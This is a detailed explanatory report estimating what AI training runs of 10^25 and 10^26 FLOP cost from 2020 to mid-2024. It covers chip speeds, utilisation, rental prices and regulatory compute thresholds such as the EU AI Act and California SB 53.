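# The dollar cost of training runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, from 2020 to 2026 and after

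## How to price a training run of a fixed size

Artificial intelligence (AI) models like those behind chatbots contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. A computer passes text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Researchers measure the amount of arithmetic involved in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute.

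Training runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP (ten and one hundred trillion trillion) matter because lawmakers chose these amounts as thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. That threshold still stood in July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), and the rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026). California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), but the state was still working out how to implement the law in November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026). The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) also required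 developers to report to the federal government above 10^26, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

These thresholds fix an amount of arithmetic, but its price changes with chips and rental markets. A training run that only a handful of companies can afford one year may be affordable for many more a few years later. Article 51 obliges the European Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives "increased hardware efficiency" as one possible reason. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

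### From a model's size to its training compute

For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a short rule gives the training compute to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP each parameter requires when the model processes one token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. On the way forward through the model, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. On the way back, it calculates how the error depends on the parameter, and how it depends on the incoming number so that earlier layers can learn too. Each of these calculations takes another 2 FLOP. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which are a small share of the total unless the texts are very long.

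A model with 100 billion parameters thus takes about 17 trillion tokens of training to reach 10^25 FLOP, and one with 500 billion parameters takes about 33 trillion to reach 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of the Californian one.

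Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The rule still works for these models if one counts only the parameters that a token passes through, which may be a tenth of the total or less.

### The formula

A threshold run is a training run that uses exactly 10^25 or exactly 10^26 FLOP. Its cost follows from four numbers:

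cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, the speed of a chip. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that training achieves. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the expression in brackets is the number of useful operations that one chip completes in an hour. Dividing the size of the run by this number gives the number of GPU-hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the usual kind of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Cloud companies rent out computing by the GPU-hour.

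NVIDIA's H100 chip, for example, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 396 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.42 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7.0 million GPU-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2.00 per GPU-hour, that costs $14 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times as many hours and costs $140 million.

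Doubling the rent doubles the cost, and doubling the chip's speed at the same rent halves it. The number of chips does not affect the cost as long as utilisation stays the same, because a cluster twice the size finishes in half the time. Better algorithms allow a run of 10^25 FLOP to produce a better model, but they do not change the price of its FLOP.

The research institute Epoch AI used closely related formulas in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) to estimate the computing cost of 124 AI systems from 2009 to 2022. Epoch AI warned that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates, partly because the training compute of most systems was also an estimate. The size of a threshold run is exact by definition, so the remaining uncertainty is in the utilisation and the price of a GPU-hour.

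### Peak speeds and GPU-hours, chip by chip

The most common mistake in reading a chip's peak speed off its data sheet halves the estimated cost. The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. The figure has an asterisk because it assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in a model whose parameters contain zeros in a regular pattern. According to NVIDIA's technical description of the chip, sparsity doubles the standard speed. Ordinary training is dense, meaning that the parameters are not zero and the chip has to do all the multiplications, so the correct peak speed is half the listed figure, or 989 teraFLOPS. Using 1,979 in the formula would price the 10^25 run at $7 million.

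The 989 trillion FLOP/s figure is for the H100 SXM, the version that builders of large training clusters normally choose. The H100 NVL, which fits into more ordinary servers, has a dense speed of about 835 trillion FLOP/s and would need 8.3 million GPU-hours for the same run.

NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives 36 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion FLOP/s), again with an asterisk, for a board of eight B200s, which are chips of the following generation. Each chip therefore has a peak of 4,500 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity and 2,250 trillion without. The GB200 combines GPUs of the same generation with NVIDIA's general-purpose processors. The hardware vendor Exxact lists 360 petaFLOPS for a rack of 72 of these GPUs, or 5,000 trillion FLOP/s each. Exxact's figure for the B200 board in 4-bit arithmetic equals the one that NVIDIA marks with an asterisk, so Exxact's numbers very probably include sparsity,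 which would make the dense speed of each GPU in the GB200 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. The table also includes two older chips, the V100, with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and the A100, with a dense peak of 312 trillion.

All figures in the table rest on the standard assumption, which is 40% utilisation of the chip's dense 16-bit peak speed.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | GPU-hours per 10^25 FLOP | Chips for a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP | Rent at which the run costs as much as on an H100 at $2.00 |
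|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 56 million | 23,000 | $0.25 |
| A100 | 312 | 22 million | 9,300 | $0.63 |
| H100 | 989 | 7.0 million | 2,900 | $2.00 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 3.1 million | 1,300 | $4.55 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 2,500 | 2.8 million | 1,200 | $5.06 |

For 10^26 FLOP, the hours and the numbers of chips are ten times as large. The last column helps in comparing rents across chip generations. A B200 at $4.00 an hour is cheaper for training than an H100 at $2.00, because the run needs fewer than half as many hours. An A100 is not a bargain at $1.00, despite the lower hourly rent.

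Chips can also work with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, at higher peak speeds. Developers who train in these formats may pay less than the standard assumption implies, and this saving has been important since 2024.

### How many chips a run needs

A single H100 would need about 800 years to complete 10^25 FLOP. Developers want a result within months, before rivals overtake the model and the chips lose value, so they divide the work among thousands of chips running in parallel. Completing the required 7.0 million GPU-hours in 100 days (2,400 hours) takes about 2,900 H100s, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes about 29,000. At the H100's maximum rated power of 700 watts, the chips would draw about 2 megawatts for the smaller run and 20 for the larger, not counting cooling, networking and the rest of the servers.

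Finding a large enough cluster is a barrier apart from the money. A customer can rent eight GPUs with a credit card, but few providers offer 29,000 in one place on one fast network, and usually only after negotiation. The 2023 executive order made cluster size a separate ground for reporting, covering clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and fast connections within a single data centre. That is about 100,000 H100s at their dense speed, enough to finish a 10^26 run in 29 days at 40% utilisation. A developer who used 29,000 GPUs for 100 days could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster far below the reporting threshold.

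### Utilisation

No chip runs at its peak speed for long, because the peak assumes that its arithmetic units have new numbers to work on in every clock cycle, and in training they often have to wait. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split it across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results during each training step and combine their corrections to the parameters at the end of it. This traffic grows with the number of chips. When different chips hold successive layers of the model, the later ones also sit idle until they receive results from the earlier ones.

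Utilisation is usually measured as model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. To save memory, engineers often have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. This repeated work keeps the chips busy but is not counted, so it lowers MFU.

Failures also waste some of the chip time. The chips in a large run work in step, and one faulty chip or cable can halt all of them until engineers restart the run from the last saved copy. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. It had automated most of the recovery and kept the cluster productive more than 90% of the time.

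Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently than dense ones. Each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back, which adds traffic between chips, while the arithmetic per token is small. The router, the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts, may also send many tokens to one expert and few to another, leaving some chips idle until the busiest one finishes.

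Published utilization figures for large runs lie mostly between 35% and 45%. Google reported 46% for PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters that it trained on its own chips and presented in 2022. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, on up to 16,384 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a mixture-of-experts model, on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed. The GPU-hours it disclosed at the end of 2024 imply roughly 35% of the 16-bit peak, which DeepSeek needed faster 8-bit arithmetic to reach. Since then the leading American developers have published little about their largest runs, so the range may not describe the newest clusters well.

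Developers tend to report the utilisation of a run while it is working properly, but a cloud customer pays for every hour, including those lost to failures and restarts. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours in all. For a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that implies a utilisation of roughly 35%, several points below what Meta measured during training. Epoch AI also assumed 35% in its 2023 estimates. By this measure, the standard assumption of 40% describes a well-managed run, and a less experienced team should expect lower utilisation.

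The next table gives the cost of the two threshold runs on H100s at $2.00 per GPU-hour for other values.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.4 million | $18.7 million | $187 million |
| 35% | 8.0 million | $16.0 million | $160 million |
| 40% | 7.0 million | $14.0 million | $140 million |
| 50% | 5.6 million | $11.2 million | $112 million |

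Cost is inversely proportional to utilisation, so a fall in utilisation adds more to the bill than an equal rise saves. Dropping from 40% to 30% adds $4.7 million to the cost of the 10^25 FLOP run, while rising from 40% to 50% saves $2.8 million. Even so, a run at 30% costs less than 1.7 times as much as one at 50%, and chip rental prices have changed by more than that within a few years.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more per operation

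The figures so far describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now follow it with a growing amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. SB 53 explicitly counts this stage and fine-tuning toward its 10^26 operations. An operation in reinforcement learning can be much more expensive than one in pre-training, because the model spends much of the time generating text.

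Generating text uses a chip less efficiently than pre-training because the chip must read from memory more often. In pre-training the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. When a model generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each one. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes and perform 989 trillion operations a second, so it must perform about 295 operations per byte read to reach its peak speed. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token, or one operation per byte. An H100 generating a single answer at a time therefore runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

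Engineers work around this by having the chip generate many answers at once, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. With 100 answers at once, the ceiling rises to about a third of the chip's peak. In practice the chip stays below that ceiling, because it must also store and reread a record of every unfinished answer, and because long answers keep a batch running after the short ones have finished.

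Suppose, for illustration, that writing answers runs at 10% utilisation and learning from them at the standard 40%. By the same count as before, writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6. The chip time for these 8 FLOP per parameter is then proportional to 2 ÷ 0.10 + 6 ÷ 0.40 = 35. Average utilisation is 8 ÷ 35, or 23%, so each operation costs 1.75 times as much as in pre-training. If reinforcement learning made up a fifth of the FLOP in a 10^25 run, the cost on H100s at $2.00 would rise from $14 million to about $16 million. If it made up the whole run, the cost would be near $25 million.

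The price per FLOP also depends on which operations are counted. SB 53 refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems to include generating text as well as training on it. If a rule excluded generation, the chips would run for the same hours but fewer operations would count, so the price per counted FLOP in the hypothetical case would be 2.3 times that of pre-training. The standard assumption of 40% utilization fits a run that is mostly pre-training, but it understates the cost of one with a large share of reinforcement learning.

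### What a GPU-hour costs, and to whom

The last variable in the formula, the price per GPU-hour, can differ for the same chip on the same day because cloud companies sell it on several kinds of terms.

The spot price is the rent for spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. It is often the lowest price on offer. Spot capacity suits small jobs that can stop and resume, but a run that needs thousands of linked chips for a hundred days can hardly depend on it. The on-demand price is the rent for capacity by the hour, which the provider does not normally interrupt. Customers pay extra because they make no commitment beyond the hour. Both are short-term prices and change quickly during shortages and gluts.

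Under a contract, the customer reserves a number of chips for months or years at a fixed rent, which is usually below the on-demand price when chips are plentiful. Large training runs generally use such contracts. The formula leaves out the cost of reserved time beyond the run itself. A developer who signs for a year to carry out a single 100-day run pays for all 365 days. For 2,900 H100s at $2.00 an hour each, the year costs about $51 million, of which the run accounts for $14 million. The lower figure is the right price of the run only if the developer has other work for the chips or can sublet them in the remaining months, as is usually the case for companies that train and serve models all year.

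The largest developers own many of their chips or have long-term partners who do, so their runs should be priced at the ownership cost per GPU-hour. This consists of a share of the purchase and building costs, plus the cost of capital, power and upkeep. Epoch AI's simplest version divides a chip's price by the hours it will work before replacement, assumed to be two years' worth, and leaves out other costs, including switches and cables. A cloud company has to cover its costs and hopes to earn a margin, so Epoch AI regards rents, especially on-demand rents, as an upper bound on what a run costs an owner. This normally holds, but in a glut a provider with idle chips may accept any rent that exceeds the cost of power and upkeep, and renting can then be cheaper than owning.

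## 2020 to 2022: the V100 and the A100

In 2020 no training run had come near 10^25 FLOP. The largest language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in the middle of that year. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of 10^25. Any price for a 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP run in 2020 is therefore hypothetical, but it can be based on real chips and their rental prices, starting from a well-known estimate of GPT-3's cost.

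### Scaling up GPT-3

Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, estimated that training GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li assumed that a V100, NVIDIA's main training chip at the time, would perform 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need 355 years to train GPT-3, and Lambda charged $1.50 per GPU-hour. At the same speed and price, 10^25 FLOP would have taken 99 million GPU-hours and cost about $150 million, and 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $1.5 billion.

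The standard assumption of 40% utilisation gives a much lower figure. The V100 then needs 56 million GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP, which cost $83 million at $1.50 an hour. The whole difference comes from the assumed speed. The V100's 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s depends on its Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply matrices. Li started from the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 14 trillion FLOP/s and doubled it, reasoning that 16-bit training rarely ran more than two to four times as fast as 32-bit in practice. The result, 28 trillion FLOP/s, is only 22% of the peak.

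This was a good guess, since Google later put GPT-3's utilisation at 21% in a comparison with its own chips. Engineers in 2020 had little experience of splitting such large models across thousands of chips, so $150 million is probably closer to what a customer would have paid at Lambda's rental price. With the techniques of a few years later, the same chips could have done the training run for $83 million.

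Most V100s also cost more than $1.50 an hour. Oracle (2020) charged $2.95 on demand in May 2020. *Amazon EC2 P3 Instances*, an undated AWS price list, gives V100 prices of $3.06 on demand, $1.99 with a one-year commitment and $1.05 with a three-year commitment. Under the standard assumption, the 10^25 FLOP run would cost $170 million, $111 million and $58 million at these AWS prices.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-3 cost only $1.1 million to train, a quarter of Li's figure. Its formula for the cost of owning chips converts a V100's purchase price of about $9,000 to $0.52 an hour, which puts 10^25 FLOP at $35 million. The $35 million covers only the chips and assumes 35% utilisation, which is higher than OpenAI achieved.

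### Renting A100s

NVIDIA announced the A100 in May 2020. It is 2.5 times as fast as the V100, which cuts the 10^25 run to 22 million GPU-hours. Oracle began renting it out on 30 September at $3.05 an hour. AWS followed in November. According to Neowin's *Amazon unveils the next generation of EC2 instances*, a machine with eight A100s cost $32.77 an hour on demand ($4.10 per GPU), $19.22 with a one-year commitment ($2.40 per GPU) and $11.57 with a three-year commitment ($1.45 per GPU).

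There is less evidence for 2021. SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts A2 VMs powered by Nvidia A100 GPUs* (2021) reported prices from $0.87 an hour in March, but prog.world's *A2 VMs*, a translation of Google's announcement, gives that price for spot capacity. AWS seems to have kept its on-demand price at the 2020 launch level until 2025. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) reports a 33% cut, and Holori's *AWS p4d.24xlarge Price* lists the eight-GPU machine at $21.96 an hour after the cut, which is 33% below the launch price.

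Cheaper offers had appeared by late 2022. *Lambda GPU Cloud for Deep Learning*, by a Lambda employee, mitesh, advertised A100s on demand at $1.10. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveyed start-ups and larger companies around the end of the year and found a baseline of about $1.50 for clusters of 256 A100s with fast networking.

| Year | Chip and terms | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
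|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | V100, Lambda | $1.50 | $83 million | $830 million |
| 2020 | V100, Oracle, on demand | $2.95 | $164 million | $1.6 billion |
| 2020 | A100, Oracle, on demand | $3.05 | $68 million | $680 million |
| 2020 | A100, AWS, on demand | $4.10 | $91 million | $910 million |
| 2020 | A100, AWS, one-year commitment | $2.40 | $53 million | $530 million |
| 2020 | A100, AWS, three-year commitment | $1.45 | $32 million | $320 million |
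| 2021 | A100, AWS, on demand | $4.10 | $91 million | $910 million |
| 2021 | A100, Google, spot | $0.87 | $19 million | $190 million |
| 2022 | A100, AWS, on demand | $4.10 | $91 million | $910 million |
| 2022 | A100, typical large cluster | $1.50 | $33 million | $330 million |
| 2022 | A100, Lambda, on demand | $1.10 | $24 million | $240 million |

The rows for committed capacity and large clusters are the most relevant, because spot capacity and single machines do not suit a run of this size. Based on those rows, 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $30 million to $55 million once the A100 was available. The lower end requires a three-year commitment at $1.45 per GPU-hour. Finishing in 100 days takes about 9,300 A100s, and renting that many for three years costs about $350 million.

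A commercial quotation from September 2022 falls inside this range. MosaicML, a company that trained models for other businesses, quoted about $450,000 to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 610 billion tokens. Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs*, based this on speeds measured on 256 A100s, at a utilisation of 40% or slightly more for a smaller model. The run amounts to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP would cost $41 million at the same rate. At 40% utilisation, the quoted price works out to about $1.84 per GPU-hour.

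### A faster chip or cheaper rent?

Oracle's price list of May 2020 included both chips, so comparing them there holds the market constant. The A100 cost 3% more per hour than the V100 but did 2.5 times the work, so the faster chip alone cut the cost of the 10^25 FLOP run by 59%, from $164 million to $68 million. Amazon (2020) advertised almost the same saving, "up to 60% lower cost", when it launched its own A100 machines.

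At Lambda's prices, the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run fell from $83 million in 2020, on V100s at $1.50 per GPU-hour, to $24 million in late 2022, on A100s at $1.10. That is a factor of 3.4, of which the faster chip accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the lower rent for the remaining 1.4.

These comparisons hold utilisation at 40%, but in practice it was also rising. GPT-3 reached 21% on V100s. In Google's comparison, Megatron-Turing NLG, which has about 530 billion parameters and was trained on 2,240 A100s in 2021, reached 30%. MosaicML reached 40% a year later, though on far fewer chips. For a customer who went from Li's speed in 2020 to 40% utilisation on Lambda's A100s in 2022, the cost of 10^25 FLOP would have fallen from about $150 million to $24 million. Better engineering contributed a factor of 1.8 to that drop, more than cheaper rent did.

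### How close real runs came

Google's PaLM, presented in April 2022, took about a quarter of 10^25 FLOP to train. Papernotes' *PaLM* gives 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, and six times their product is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim, who researches AI computing, called it the most compute-intensive model trained until then, as far as was publicly known. Google trained a version of PaLM further on mathematics to make Minerva, which added only about 8% to the compute.

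Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed and the utilisation. According to the passage of Google's paper that Heim quotes, PaLM was trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 for another 336, or 8.4 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s. If the reported utilisation of 46% had held throughout, the total would be 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 50% more than the first estimate. The hours include downtime and repeated steps, which explains at least part of the gap. The first method is better here because Google published both the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

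PaLM provides another check on the price. Epoch AI collected three outside estimates of its training cost at cloud rental prices, of $9.2 million, $17 million and $23.1 million, which scale to between $36 million and $91 million for 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's own formula gave $3.2 million for PaLM, or $13 million for 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI considered such estimates about four times too low on average. With that correction, a 10^25 FLOP run would have cost about $50 million in 2022.

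The first model generally believed to have passed 10^25 FLOP is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in March 2023. OpenAI has never published its size or training compute. The usual figure comes from a July 2023 article by SemiAnalysis. As LongPort (2023) summarised it, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation, for 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Frequent failures and the traffic between so many chips kept utilisation down. Assuming $1 per GPU-hour, SemiAnalysis put the cost at $63 million, or $29 million per 10^25 FLOP. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) later estimated that the run cost the owner of the chips $40 million.

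Epoch AI grades the compute estimates in its database of AI models. It expects those labeled "confident" to be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. For some models it knows neither the size nor the hardware. It inferred the compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024), for example, from benchmark scores. Even an error of a factor of 3 would put GPT-4 anywhere between 0.7 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it probably crossed the European threshold and almost certainly stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

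### Was 10^26 possible?

Cost and cluster size were both obstacles to a run of 10^26 FLOP. Finishing one in 100 days at 40% utilisation would take 93,000 A100s, and no known cluster was close to that size. When Oracle began offering the A100, its clusters went up to 512 GPUs. AWS offered just over 4,000, which Neowin described as twice as many as any other cloud provider.

| Cluster | Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
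|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 2020 | 512 A100s | 5 years | 50 years |
| AWS, 2020 | 4,000 A100s | 8 months | 6 years |
| Google, for PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 6 months | 5 years |
| OpenAI, for GPT-4, 2022 | 25,000 A100s | 5 weeks | 1 year |

A patient developer could thus have rented enough chips for 10^25 FLOP from late 2020. Of the clusters listed, only OpenAI's could have completed 10^26 FLOP in a reasonable time, and the run would have taken about 14 months at the utilisation OpenAI reportedly achieved with GPT-4. That was possible in principle, but it would have occupied the cluster until newer chips made it obsolete. For comparison, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that the largest site of December 2025 could complete that many runs in a month, a rate at which 10^26 FLOP takes about a week.

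### What forecasters expected

Epoch AI's study of January 2023 also projected future training costs. Across its 124 systems, the cost of the final training run had roughly tripled every year since 2009. If that trend continued, an average notable system would cost $500 million in 2030. Among the 25 largest systems since late 2015, the cost had grown by only about 60% a year, and at that rate one of the largest systems would cost only $80 million in 2030.

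Extending the faster trend from Minerva gave about $60 million for the most expensive run at the start of 2025. Epoch AI thought this too low and settled on $380 million, with a 90% range from $55 million to $1.5 billion. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had predicted $1 billion for the same date. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, at a policy research centre in Washington, had put the largest run of 2021 at $450 million, and Epoch AI was 70% confident that the true figure was less than a tenth of that. The later estimates of $40 million to $63 million for GPT-4, an even larger run of 2022, support Epoch AI's view.

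The forecast for 2025 was also fairly accurate. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At an illustrative $2.00 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $170 million to $790 million.

These forecasts are all for the largest training run at a given time, whose cost rose because developers kept using more compute. Epoch AI expected the cost of a fixed amount of compute to fall, because it assumed price-performance (computing speed per dollar of hardware) would keep doubling about every two and a half years. On that assumption, a 10^25 FLOP run that cost $50 million in mid-2022 would cost about $25 million by the start of 2025.

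## 2023 to mid-2024: the H100 shortage and dollar figures in law

Cloud companies began offering NVIDIA's H100 in the spring of 2023. Its dense 16-bit peak is 3.2 times that of the A100. A 10^25 FLOP run cost about $33 million on a typical A100 cluster in late 2022, and would have cost less than $11 million on H100s at the same rent of $1.50 an hour. The run actually cost about twice that in 2023, because H100s were scarce and rented for about $3 an hour.

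### Why H100s were scarce

Demand for AI chips jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (August 2023), based partly on conversations with cloud executives and founders of AI companies, estimated that companies wanted about 432,000 H100s. At $35,000 each, those would have cost about $15 billion. Pascal called the figures ballpark guesses and warned of some double counting. For comparison, NVIDIA's whole data-centre business had taken in only $4.28 billion between February and April 2023.

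Supply could not catch up quickly, because only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chip and production took about six months. The bottleneck was packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and the memory was also hard to make. Pascal expected a start-up that ordered 5,000 H100s in August 2023 to get 2,000 to 4,000 after four or five months and the rest after about six.

NVIDIA raised its prices, but not enough to bring demand down to supply, so it also rationed the chips by deciding how many each cloud company could buy. According to Pascal, it favoured clouds whose end customers were well-known or promising AI companies. One cloud executive suspected that the scarcity led companies to hoard chips, which made it worse. *GPU Shortage Intensifies* (2023) reported that cloud providers ran short first and that the shortage then spread to AI companies of all sizes. Server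 manufacturers used the shortage to widen their margins, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), so cloud companies paid more for each machine and had more to recover in rent.

### What the two runs cost on H100s

Most GPU rentals are privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, and posted prices can differ a good deal from what these customers pay. SemiAnalysis therefore surveys providers and buyers, now more than 100 in total. The contract rents in the table come from SemiAnalysis and are for one-year contracts, typically with a quarter due in advance. Each range covers the middle half of surveyed prices.

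The other rows are short-term or posted prices. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*, a late-2023 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the prices for CoreWeave and Voltage Park, two neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips). In the second quarter of 2024, SemiAnalysis's spot index was higher than its on-demand price. Spot capacity normally costs less than on-demand capacity, so the index probably gives a lot of weight to expensive providers.

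| Period | Terms | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | One-year contract | $2.70–3.40 | $19–24 million | $190–239 million |
| Second half of 2023 | One-year contract | $2.65–3.30 | $19–23 million | $186–232 million |
| Second half of 2023 | Spot index | $6.62 | $46 million | $465 million |
| Late 2023 | CoreWeave, lowest posted price | $4.76 | $33 million | $334 million |
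| Late 2023 | Voltage Park, advertised price | $1.89 | $13 million | $133 million |
| First quarter of 2024 | One-year contract | $2.50–3.10 | $18–22 million | $176–218 million |
| First quarter of 2024 | Spot index | $5.78 | $41 million | $406 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | One-year contract | $2.20–2.50 | $15–18 million | $154–176 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | On demand | $3.90 | $27 million | $274 million |

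The contract rows are the best guide to the cost of a run of this size. Voltage Park's offer was much cheaper, but the company leased at most 4,088 H100s to a customer, and only for a full year. That many chips would take 72 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and almost two years to perform 10^26. The advertised price of $1.89 also may not have applied to the largest leases.

Start-ups typically signed contracts worth $10 million to $50 million over three years, according to Pascal. At an illustrative $2.50 an hour, $50 million pays for 20 million GPU-hours, nearly three times what a 10^25 FLOP run needs. Spread over three years, however, those hours amount to only about 760 chips running continuously, which would take more than a year to finish the run. A start-up could therefore afford a 10^25 FLOP run but have too few chips to complete it quickly.

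At $3.05 per GPU-hour, the middle of the contract range for early 2023, the 10^25 FLOP run cost $21 million on H100s, 36% less than on A100s at $1.50. The two would cost the same if H100s rented for about $4.75, which is almost exactly CoreWeave's posted price.

The 36% saving assumes 40% utilisation on both chips, which was probably too high for the H100 in its first year. Pascal, citing MosaicML, reported that the H100 trained 2.3 times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit precision. If the A100 ran at 40% of its peak, the H100 therefore ran at only 29%. The run would then have taken 9.7 million GPU-hours and cost about $30 million at $3.05 per GPU-hour, hardly less than on A100s a few months earlier. A cloud executive told Pascal that the two chips offered about equal value for training, but a researcher quoted in the same article thought the H100 was up to three times as efficient for one and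 a half to two times the cost.

A100s had become more expensive too. One buyer said Oracle had quoted close to $4 an hour for 80 GB A100s, nearly twice Google's quote on the same terms. At $2 an hour, a 10^25 FLOP run on A100s costs $45 million. Developers who had to rent in 2023 therefore often had good reason to choose the H100, even though it was not especially good value by 2022 standards.

### Checking the formula against Llama 3.1 405B

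Llama 3.1 405B offers a direct test of the formula. Dividing the training compute in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) by the GPU-hours on the model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B*, gives the work done per hour:

3.8 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 30.84 million GPU-hours = 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour

This is 342 trillion FLOP/s, or 35% of the H100's dense peak of 989 trillion. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 8.1 million GPU-hours, 16% more than the 7.0 million under the standard assumption. At the contract rents of early 2024, those 8.1 million hours would have cost $20 million to $25 million. The whole Llama run would have cost a renter $77 million to $96 million, although Meta trained the model on its own clusters.

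Interruptions explain part of the gap between this 35% and the 41% utilisation that Meta measured on 16,384 chips during training. With 90% of the elapsed time productive, the 41% falls to 37%.

Most of the remaining gap seems to come from how FLOP are counted. Meta's total of 3.8 × 10^25 is six times the parameters times the tokens, which leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for the same model count 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for each text of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than Meta's rule gives. By NVIDIA's count, the Llama run used 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 38% utilisation, and 10^25 FLOP takes 7.5 million GPU-hours. The GPU-hours may also include some fine-tuning after pre-training, in which case the main run's utilisation was slightly higher still. The run therefore cost somewhere between 6% and 16% more than the standard assumption of 40% utilisation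 implies.

Meta's smaller models used their GPUs less efficiently. The 70-billion-parameter version took 7.0 million GPU-hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies a utilisation of only 25%. Meta probably put less effort into tuning these runs, since they used far fewer GPU-hours. At 25% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would take 11 million GPU-hours and cost $28 million to $34 million at early-2024 contract rental prices.

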